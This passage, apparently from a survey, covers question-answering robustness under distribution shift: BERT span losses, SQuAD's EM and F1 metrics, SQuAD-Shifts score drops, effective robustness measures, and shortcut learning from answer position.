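# Robustness of question-answering models to distribution shift, and training on perturbed inputs as a remedy

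## Question-answering systems, their scores and the kinds of shift they meet

Question answering is the task of giving a short, correct answer to a question asked in ordinary language. In the form that robustness researchers study most, a program receives a question and a passage of text, and must find or write the answer that the passage supports. Search engines and dialogue systems can use these programs. People can also use them to get answers from medical, legal or news documents faster than they could by reading.

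Developers usually train a question-answering model on one large collection of examples and then apply it to text from other sources. A model trained on encyclopedia articles may have to answer questions about newspaper stories or product reviews. This mismatch between training data and later data is called distribution shift, and it lowers models' accuracy. One family of remedies alters the training inputs, either by editing their words or by adding noise to the numbers that represent those words. Researchers hope that a model trained to answer correctly despite such changes will also handle unfamiliar text.

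### From a pretrained model to an answer

Most of the models in this literature start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the model that later work on question answering copied most. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000, and looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its word embedding. It adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks whether the token belongs to the question or to the passage. A stack of network layers, the encoder, then turns each sum into a new vector that depends on all the surrounding text. The encoder's output for "plant" therefore differs beside "reactor" and beside "leaf", even though the word embedding is the same.

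During pretraining, BERT learns to predict missing words. The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces most of the tokens there with a blank marker and some with a random word, and leaves the rest unchanged. BERT has to predict the original token at each selected position. So a model of this kind has already been trained on corrupted text before it is trained to answer questions, though with a different goal. Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples of one task, starting from the pretrained parameters and adjusting all of them. Question-answering researchers mostly apply perturbations during fine-tuning.

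An extractive model answers by marking a span of the passage. Write $h_i$ for the encoder's output at passage token $i$. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, $w_s$ for the start of the answer and $w_e$ for its end, and the model turns their dot products with every $h_i$ into two probability distributions over positions:

$$P_{\text{start}}(i)=\frac{e^{w_s\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_s\cdot h_j}},\qquad P_{\text{end}}(i)=\frac{e^{w_e\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_e\cdot h_j}}$$

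If the correct answer runs from position $s^*$ to position $e^*$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}=-\log P_{\text{start}}(s^*)-\log P_{\text{end}}(e^*)$$

A model that gives the right start a probability of 0.5 and the right end a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.693 + 0.223, or about 0.92. The loss reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on both correct positions. To answer a question, the program chooses the start and end with the highest combined score, among pairs in which the end does not come before the start. *Tourism Question Answer System in Indian Language using Domain-Adapted Foundation Models* (2025) still uses this loss to fine-tune BERT and its relative RoBERTa.

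*Retrieving and Reading* (2021), a survey of systems that search for their own passages, notes that extractive models assume the passage contains the answer. Devlin and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the model select a special token in front of the input as both the start and end of the span, to indicate "no answer". The model returns a real span only if its score exceeds the "no answer" score by a set margin.

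A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary. Most such models in this field pair an encoder with a decoder, a second network that reads the encoder's output and the answer so far. For a question $q$, a passage $c$ and an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the probability of the answer is a product, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$p(a\mid q,c)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(a_k\mid a_{<k},q,c),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(a_k\mid a_{<k},q,c)$$

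Here $a_{<k}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $k$. Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, compare the two kinds of model on the same extractive datasets. The generative loss does not tie the answer to the passage's wording. *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks* (2022) points out that the answer therefore becomes a separate string, which the program has to tokenize separately from the passage. Because its answers need not copy the passage, a generative model can also combine or rephrase facts, or answer without a passage.

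Both losses decrease as the model assigns higher probability to the reference answer given the input. A training method that changes only the input can therefore work with either.

### SQuAD, exact match and F1

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from models trained on one dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. Paid crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the smallest piece of text that answered each one. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For a paragraph about weather, for example, one worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted "gravity".

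The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. Even so, workers could see the answer as they wrote the question, unlike someone typing a query into a search engine. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each development and test question from other workers, because people often disagree about where an answer begins and ends. They divided the articles at random into training, development and test sets. A standard SQuAD score is therefore an in-distribution score, meaning that the test data come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution score uses test data from a different source.

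Two measures, both running from 0 to 100, are standard. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the predicted answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats prediction and reference as unordered bags of words and computes precision (the share of predicted words that the reference contains) and recall (the share of reference words that the prediction contains). F1 is their harmonic mean:

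$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "AFC champion Denver Broncos". Two of the four predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/2. F1 is therefore 0.67, or 67 on a 100-point scale, and EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the evaluation script keeps the best score, then averages over all questions. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

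Neither measure tracks correctness perfectly. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that human answers differed mainly over inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and EM counts such a pair as a failure. F1 can give credit to a wrong answer. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and the model answers "19 October 1521", two of three words match and F1 is 0.67, although the date is wrong. A change in a model's score on new text can therefore reflect a difference in how it chooses span boundaries as well as a difference in understanding, so it helps to look at EM and F1 together.

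### What changes when the data change

Let $x$ be the input, a question with its passage, and $y$ the answer. The probability of meeting a given example factors into two parts:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor describes which questions and passages appear, and the second describes which answer is correct for a given input. Either can differ between training and test data, and researchers name the kinds of shift according to what differs.

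In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from the *New York Times*, in which a speaker reminisces about large families in his neighbourhood and mentions that Robert F. Kennedy's had "11 kids". The question is how many kids Kennedy had. Chatty first-person speech is rare in Wikipedia, where SQuAD's passages come from, but a SQuAD annotator would also have marked "11" as the answer.

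In concept shift, by contrast, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, a second dataset might use the same weather paragraph and question but ask annotators for the complete phrase instead of the smallest piece of text. The reference answer would then be "falls under gravity", and a model trained on the first dataset would lose points for answering "gravity". Changes in a word's meaning can have a similar effect. Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2023), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, observe that "plant" in a question may mean a power plant in Wikipedia and a living organism in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. A passage in the input will often make the meaning clear, so this cause matters most when a system has to find the passage itself or answer without one.

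In full shift, both factors change. A model trained on SQuAD would face full shift if a hospital used it on patient records (new text) and expected answers to include a drug's dose as well as its name (a new convention). Dua and colleagues devised a test that estimates a dataset's type of shift from a few labelled examples, and they classed CliCR, a set of medical questions, as full shift.

Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what Dua and colleagues call concept shift. It also notes that researchers commonly assume a change of domain is a covariate shift, although such a change can also alter the right answers. "Domain" has no precise definition, but it roughly means a collection of texts with a common topic or style.

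A remedy that uses only the original training data may help under covariate shift, because the training labels are still valid and the model has to apply what it learned from them to unfamiliar inputs. Under concept shift, the same input can have one answer in training and another in testing, and training on altered versions of the original inputs cannot teach the model the new answer.

Shifts also differ in origin. A shift is natural if it comes from collecting new text elsewhere, and synthetic if it comes from altering existing test examples. Miller and colleagues built natural test sets from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, repeating the SQuAD procedure almost exactly so that little besides the source text would vary. Models lost accuracy on all of them, by amounts that depended on the source. Comparisons between existing datasets are harder to interpret, because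 the way of gathering questions, the workers and the web interface usually change along with the text. Miller and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which a program adds a misleading sentence to each Wikipedia passage without making the original answer wrong. Synthetic shifts give an experimenter tight control over what changes, but success on them may not carry over to natural shifts.

The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used. Domain adaptation uses some text or labelled examples from the target domain during training, while domain generalization uses none. The usual experiment in perturbation training is a strict form of domain generalization, in which researchers fine-tune a model on SQuAD alone and then test it on several domains not used in training.

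### Training on perturbed inputs

Let $T$ be a perturbation, any operation that alters an input, and let $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example, in either its extractive or its generative form. Perturbation training looks for the parameters that minimize

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\,\ell(\theta;T(x),y)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second trains the model to give the same answer after the input is altered, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. For example, in *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) weight an original and a perturbed term equally and add a penalty that controls the noise.

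Methods differ mostly in $T$, which may replace, delete or insert words, or shift or scale the numbers in word embeddings. An altered embedding need not correspond to any real word. The perturbation may follow a fixed rule, be drawn at random, or be the change that most increases the model's loss. For extractive models, inserting a sentence before the answer moves the answer's start and end positions, so the program has to update them, whereas adding noise to embeddings leaves all positions unchanged.

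The recipe works only if two conditions hold. First, $T$ must keep the answer correct, because the second term pairs $T(x)$ with the old $y$. Such a perturbation is called answer-preserving. Many operations on images preserve the answer; for example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Fewer operations on text do. Lee and colleagues show an automatic rewriting method replacing the name "Hesburgh" with "Vanroth". If the answer to a question is "Hesburgh", the perturbed example trains the model towards an answer that the passage no longer supports.

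The second condition is that $T$ must resemble the differences between source and target. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical explanation, using image and audio recognition as its cases. Some of the features that vary between domains help to predict the label everywhere, while others are accidental. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the habitat behind an animal is a real clue to its species, but the exact arrangement of trees is not. Each training domain supplies one pairing of useful and accidental features. With few domains, a model can learn these pairings as if they held everywhere, and adding examples from the same domains does not prevent this.

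For a linear model, Gao and colleagues prove that ordinary training generalizes poorly when there are fewer training domains than dimensions of domain-dependent features. Randomizing the accidental domain-dependent features while preserving the useful ones lowers the expected error on new domains. Randomizing features that do not differ between domains does not fix the problem, and randomizing all the features that do differ removes useful ones too. The proof does not cover large language models, but the reasoning roughly applies to them. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD is trained on one domain, in which every correct answer comes with edited encyclopedia prose. Varying the style of that prose might help the model, but scrambling technical terms could remove the evidence it needs to answer.

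Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) reached a compatible conclusion from experiments on images in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Training on altered images helped against a given distortion mainly when some of those images looked like images with that distortion, even if a different operation had produced them. For instance, overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture resemble motion blur.

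In text, meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Replacing words with synonyms is unlikely to change the answer, but Lee and colleagues argue that it yields too little variety to improve generalization much. Heavier rewriting can come closer to the way people write on Reddit or in a medical abstract, but it is more likely to change the answer. In domain generalization, the developer also has to choose $T$ without seeing the target. Mintun and colleagues warn that a method may score well because its perturbations happen to resemble one benchmark, and then do much less against other kinds of change.

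## How far scores fall on new text and how robustness is measured

We need to know how much accuracy ordinary models lose under distribution shift to judge whether a training method helps. Much of the evidence for question answering comes from a 2020 experiment in which Miller and colleagues ran over 100 existing models on their four new test sets. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, but researchers still use the test sets, known as SQuAD-Shifts, and interpret results in much the same way.

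### Four test sets made by one procedure

For the new Wikipedia test set, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had sampled, excluding articles already in SQuAD's training or development data. They used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared, so that later changes in language would not matter. The other three test sets used *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For all four sets, they chose passages whose lengths matched SQuAD's.

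Crowdworkers then wrote and answered questions as they had for SQuAD, with two small differences. The platform used to manage the original work no longer existed, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. Because so little else changed, a fall in score from Wikipedia to Amazon must come from the text itself or from the questions people think to ask about it.

All the models came from SQuAD's public leaderboard, which requires entrants to upload a working program, so the researchers could run each one with the exact weights and settings its developers had submitted. They ranged from BiDAF, a 2016 network, to BERT and XLNet. XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, had the highest SQuAD score in the group.

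Students and postdocs from the research team provided the human comparison, because crowdworkers do not know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes and receive no feedback. Each team member practised on 500 training examples, checking the reference answers afterwards, and the group then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set.

### Separating overfitting from the effect of new text

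A model can do worse on a new test set for reasons unrelated to the new text. Let $S$ be the original test sample, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and let $S'$ be the new sample, drawn from $\mathcal D'$. Write $L$ for a model's loss on a sample or a whole distribution. The difference between the two test results then splits into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

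The adaptivity gap arises because developers repeatedly see scores on $S$ while choosing among designs. A model can end up suited to those particular questions and look better than it is, which is called adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap is the effect of changing the source of the data, and robustness research tries to reduce it. The generalization gap comes from random variation in which questions end up in the new sample. It is small when there are thousands of questions. On the new Wikipedia set, the 95% confidence interval for a model's F1 averaged ±0.6 points.

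The new Wikipedia set can be used to estimate the adaptivity gap because $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are nearly the same there. Models lost only 1.5 F1 on average. Scores on the new questions kept rising as leaderboard scores rose, which indicates that the leaderboard progress was real. The best models lost a little more than the weakest, 2.7 points for XLNet against 0.7 for a version of BiDAF. But human readers, who had not been selected for their scores on the old questions, also lost 2.7 points, so slightly harder or noisier questions are a more likely cause than overfitting.

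### The size of the drops

| Test set | Questions | Mean model drop, F1 | Mean model drop, EM | Human drop, F1 | Slope of linear fit, F1 | R² of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.75 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

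The models' scores fell only a little on newspaper text but much more on Reddit posts and product reviews. Humans and XLNet both had an F1 of 95.1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews the humans scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. Questions with no clear answer therefore cannot explain most of the models' drop, since people who had also practised only on SQuAD could answer the same questions.

EM fell further than F1 on every set. Some of the models' wrong answers must therefore have overlapped with the right ones but started or ended in the wrong place. XLNet was an extreme case, losing nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of EM on the *New York Times* set, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores. Miller and colleagues normalized unusual characters and punctuation marks to check whether they had caused the drop, but it remained.

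### A straight line, and what its slope means

In a plot of models' scores on a new test set against their SQuAD scores, the points lie close to a straight line. The R² values in the table give the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. A model's SQuAD score therefore predicts its score on Amazon reviews fairly well, even though the Amazon score is much lower.

For a line with intercept $a$ and slope $b$, the gap between a model's two scores is

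$$x-(a+bx)=(1-b)\,x-a$$

Each additional point on SQuAD changes the gap by $1-b$, so the gap narrows as models improve if the slope $b$ is above 1. On Amazon, $b$ is 1.36, so a gain of one point on SQuAD goes with a gain of 1.36 points on Amazon, and the gap shrinks by 0.36. The version of BiDAF mentioned above scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, a gap of 21.0 points. BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two standard sizes, scored 92.7 and 80.8, a gap of 11.9. The narrowing is too slow to close the gap, because a line of slope 1.36 through BERT-Large's two scores reaches only about 90.7 on Amazon when the SQuAD score is 100.

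BERT-Large, the more accurate model, lost fewer points than BiDAF between SQuAD and Amazon, but its error grew by a larger factor. BiDAF fell 22.8 points short of a perfect score on SQuAD and 43.8 points short on Amazon, or 1.9 times as many. BERT-Large fell 7.3 and 19.2 points short, or 2.6 times as many.

Miller and colleagues repeated their fits on a probit scale, which replaces a score $x$, written as a fraction, with $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches distances near 0 and 100, where a single point is harder to gain. The line for Amazon now fits better, with an R² of 0.94, and all four slopes are now below 1, at 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95. In probit units, the gaps on Amazon are nearly the same for BiDAF (0.59) and BERT-Large (0.58). A shopper using the system would still benefit from the smaller gap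 in points, but that smaller gap is weak evidence that later models had become better at transferring what they learned.

### Question types do not explain the loss

Perhaps Reddit and Amazon simply contain more questions of the kinds that models already found hard. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by reweighting. For each category $k$ of question, they took a model's score $s_k$ on SQuAD's development set and the category's share $p'_k$ in the new test set, and predicted a new score of

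$$\sum_k p'_k\,s_k$$

Suppose half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases, on which a model scores 100, and half are places, on which it scores 75. Its overall score is 87.5. If a new test set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 82.5, so the change in mix accounts for a loss of 5 points.

The actual changes in the mix of questions and answers accounted for far less than the observed losses. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but models lost 14.0. Syntactic divergence, a measure of how differently the question and the answer sentence are built, predicted a loss of 1.9 points. The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand by the reasoning they require. The share that needs world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's rose from 8.3% in SQuAD to 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon, yet reweighting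 by reasoning type predicted almost no loss. The share that requires combining several sentences was 16.7% on both the *New York Times* and Amazon sets, although models lost 3.8 points on the *New York Times* set and 17.4 on Amazon.

Passage length and faulty questions did not explain the drops either. When annotators removed malformed questions and answers from the Amazon set, average model scores changed by less than 0.1 point.

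Reweighting assumes that a model does equally well on a given type of question wherever the passage comes from. Its failure suggests that this is wrong, and that a question about a place, for example, becomes harder for the model when the passage is a Reddit post. The categories are broad, and 192 questions is a small sample, so a finer classification might explain more. The researchers also found that models lost proportionally less on questions where all the annotators had given the same answer, which tend to be clearer.

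### Effective robustness

Scores on new text rise with scores on familiar text, so a better result on Amazon does not by itself show that a training method has made a model more robust. The model may simply be better at question answering in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two image classifiers. Under a shift, one falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

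Their solution was to compare each model with the trend. Let $\beta(x)$ be the out-of-distribution score that one would expect from a standard model with in-distribution score $x$, according to a line fitted to many standard models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{score}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{score}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is zero for a model on the line and positive for a model above it. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the measure to question answering, using ordinary fully fine-tuned models to fit the line.

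For example, XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet on the SQuAD leaderboard, scored 94.9 on SQuAD, 2.2 points more than BERT-Large. At a slope of 1.36, a 2.2-point lead on SQuAD predicts a 3.0-point lead on Amazon. BERT-Large scored 80.8 on Amazon, so the expected score for XLNet-123 is 83.8. It scored 85.7, which is 1.9 points higher. The original XLNet, also on the leaderboard, scored slightly higher on SQuAD, at 95.1, so the same calculation predicts 84.1 on Amazon. It scored 81.7, which is 2.4 points below the prediction.

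This calculation is approximate because it treats BERT-Large as lying exactly on the line. XLNet-123's advantage falls to 1.0 point if the starting point is a tuned version of BERT that scored 93.3 and 82.5, and rises to 4.3 points if it is an older model that scored 85.9 and 69.2. The proper baseline is the line fitted to the whole collection of models, which averages out their individual peculiarities.

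The choice of scale also affects measured effective robustness. On the probit scale, where the slope is 0.95, BERT-Large's scores give XLNet-123 an expected score of 85.2, and its advantage shrinks to about half a point. That is within the ±0.6 margin of sampling error on XLNet-123's Amazon score. Small values of effective robustness therefore deserve caution, especially for models near the top of the range.

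Some models score clearly higher on new text than the linear trend predicts. Miller and colleagues also tested five entrants from a 2019 competition in which teams trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 87.7 on Amazon, where its score was about 4 points higher than predicted from BERT-Large and the linear slope. Many of the models trained on the additional data showed little or no improvement in robustness, and even Delphi scored below the human score of 92.1 on Amazon.

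Effective robustness can also make a useless method look good. Imagine that training on perturbed inputs lowers BERT-Large's scores from 92.7 to 88.0 on SQuAD and from 80.8 to 77.0 on Amazon. The slope of 1.36 predicts 74.4 on Amazon for a model with 88.0 on SQuAD, so the new model has gained 2.6 points of effective robustness while getting worse on both kinds of text. Taori and colleagues therefore report a second number, relative robustness, which is simply the change that a method makes to the out-of-distribution score:

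$$\tau(f')=\text{score}_{\text{out}}(f')-\text{score}_{\text{out}}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the model after the intervention. In the imagined case $\tau$ is −3.8. They found real cases of this kind among image classifiers. On a test of nearly identical video frames, models trained against worst-case pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. A method worth using should have positive values of both.

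### Misleading sentences compared with new text

Miller and colleagues ran the same models on AddSent, the test with misleading sentences described earlier. For each question, a model's score is its worst result on up to five altered passages. AddSent scores again rose with SQuAD scores, at a slope of 1.51, but the points scattered much more widely around the line. R² was 0.73, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the four natural test sets.

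Some of that scatter could come from choosing the worst passage separately for each model, but R² rises only to 0.79 in a milder version of the test that picks one of the five passages at random. The fit for AddSent is still looser on the probit scale, at 0.82 compared with at least 0.94, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference either.

Two models with equal SQuAD scores can thus differ considerably in how well they handle a misleading sentence and still do about equally well on product reviews. If resistance to misleading sentences carried over fully to new text, such models' scores on Reddit and Amazon would vary just as much. The looseness of the fits therefore suggests that robustness to attack and robustness to new text are at least partly separate. Taori and colleagues examined the link directly in 204 image classifiers. Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness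 to natural shifts weakly at best, and most of the training techniques they tested gave no protection against natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though it did not always help.

### Objections to the measure

Measuring effective robustness requires an in-distribution test set, which is a problem when models have learned from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the test set came from YFCC. In both cases, the models that had not been trained on the in-distribution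 data scored low on it, which lowered the out-of-distribution score they had to exceed to count as robust.

Shi and colleagues proposed predicting the out-of-distribution score from two in-distribution scores at once, one for each source of training data. The line becomes a plane, fitted on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the probit scale does:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

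In a comparison of ImageNet models with models trained on a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10, the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models on one shifted test set fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. The objection also applies to question answering. Delphi was trained on five datasets besides SQuAD, so its SQuAD score alone does not fully reflect its training, and part of its 4-point advantage may come from training text that was closer to product reviews. The source of the advantage matters to a claim that a training technique produces robustness, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants good answers about reviews.

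The measure also works only if there is a trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong linear relations across many image shifts, including satellite and wildlife photographs, and weaker ones for some artificial corruptions and for a dataset of tissue images. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases in which the models with the best in-distribution scores did worse out of distribution. Researchers commonly select models by their in-distribution score, and in such cases they will discard the models that do best out of distribution.

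Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the resulting out-of-distribution error. They note that shortcuts can have the same effect by keeping a model from learning the more complex features it needs.

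### Whether the trend still holds

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) is the most direct follow-up for question answering. It fine-tuned eleven pretrained language models on SQuAD, from small versions of GPT-2 and OPT to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two of its relatives, and tested them on SQuAD-Shifts. All of them fell on the same line, despite being pretrained on different mixtures of text. This was a surprise, because image models with different pretraining often follow different lines. The result suggests that a stronger pretrained model of this kind will do better on Reddit posts mainly by doing better at question answering in general.

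The same paper uses the line to predict scores on unlabelled text. The method relies on a pattern reported in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). Where accuracy follows a line from familiar to new text, the agreement between two models follows nearly the same line. Agreement here is the F1 of one model's answers against the other's, so computing it requires no reference answers. From SQuAD to Amazon, the fit for agreement had an R² of 0.94. A developer can therefore estimate the line from unlabelled reviews and use it to predict a model's score. In the 2024 experiments, these predictions missed the true scores on Reddit and Amazon by 3.5% to 5%, while the best method based on the models' own confidence missed by 7% to 9%.

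The technique works only if the models differ enough for their errors to be partly independent. Starting each fine-tuning run with different random values in the vectors that mark the start and end of an answer was the surest way to achieve this. Agreement was not a reliable guide for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. The accuracy trend itself does not hold on SearchQA, a dataset that pairs questions with text from a search engine.

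Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the trend comes from tasks other than question answering and is mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) still found the correlation in image classifiers. Larger models did better under shift, but their higher in-distribution accuracy accounted for the advantage. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes after training. It measured accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst, and found no strong correlation between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution values. However, it compared only five runs with different random seeds. Such runs usually have similar scores, so a trend is harder to see than among leaderboard models whose SQuAD scores range from about 55 to 95.

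In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling result for robustness research. They asked whether a model that scores above expectation on one out-of-distribution dataset also does so on others. To test this, they fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and evaluated them on seven such datasets at many points during training. At each point they subtracted the score that in-distribution performance would predict, which leaves something very close to effective robustness.

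The correlations followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Raw scores also varied widely. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The experiments used at most 128 training examples and a task other than question answering, so the results may not carry over directly. Still, they are a reason to distrust any perturbation method whose benefit appears on only one new domain.

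Newer language models still lose accuracy under natural shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real requests to a chatbot and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places. Another language model compared their responses with those of models trained on data from the target setting. On average, the models trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons. This rate does not measure how much worse the losing answers were, so it cannot be compared with a drop in F1.

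Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, studied how a subtler change, the editing of Wikipedia articles, affects question answering. Editors constantly revise these articles, so a passage may gradually diverge from the version a model saw in pretraining. For six datasets including SQuAD, they collected revised passages that still contained the answers, and tested eight open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They grouped the results by how similar each passage was to the Wikipedia text in the model's training data.

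Accuracy generally fell as passages became less familiar. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 71.1% on the most familiar passages to 12.5% on the least familiar. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably in part because of the test's design. Wu and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without the passage, so the remaining questions tend to be ones it gets wrong when it ignores the passage. A model that relies less on unfamiliar passages will then do worse than chance. Accuracy fell much less on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Human readers, tested on four of the datasets, showed no consistent decline as the passages changed.

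## Why models trained on one dataset fail on another

More than one rule can produce the reference answers in a model's training data. The intended rule is to read the passage and mark the part that answers the question. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answers in the training data but not in general, such as choosing the sentence that repeats the most words from the question. If both rules fit the training data equally well, the training loss does not favor the intended one. The two rules give different results only on new text, where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

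### A worked example

Suppose every passage has two sentences, one of which contains the answer. A model could use word overlap as a cue and pick the sentence that shares more words with the question. This cue is right for 90% of questions in the source domain but only 60% in the target domain, where people phrase their questions more freely. A large network can use the cue for 900 of 1,000 training examples and memorize the other 100. Its training loss is then close to zero, as it would be for a model that understood every passage, but it scores only 60% in the target domain.

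The problem can arise without memorization, because reading is hard to learn. Say the model has so far learned an imperfect version of it that is right 88% of the time in both domains. A model that is right with frequency $r$ and gives its chosen sentence a probability of $r$ has an expected loss of

$$-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.325 for the cue and 0.367 for reading, so training favours the cue. A developer who compares the two on an in-distribution test set will also choose the cue, because its accuracy is 90% and that of reading is 88%. In the target domain, however, reading would have scored 28 points higher.

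A model can also combine the cue with reading. If their errors are independent, the best combination for the source data weights each rule by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which is 2.20 for the cue and 1.99 for reading. The model therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree, so having learned to read fairly well does not improve its choices, and its accuracy is again 90% in the source and 60% in the target.

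### Answer position

Experimenters can make a cue perfectly reliable by choosing the training data. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) did this with answer position by fine-tuning BERT on only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. The model scored 37.5 F1 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 85.1 after fine-tuning on a random sample of the same size. It could extract answers well from the first sentence but seldom from elsewhere, scoring 85.8 on development questions with first-sentence answers and 12.1 on the rest. BiDAF and XLNet also scored more than 40 points lower when trained on first-sentence questions than when trained on random samples.

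Shuffling the order of the sentences in the training passages raised BERT's score to 81.9. This perturbation keeps the answers correct but spreads them over many positions. Ko and colleagues obtained a similar score, 81.6, by adding the known bias to the model's predictions during training:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\,b\big)$$

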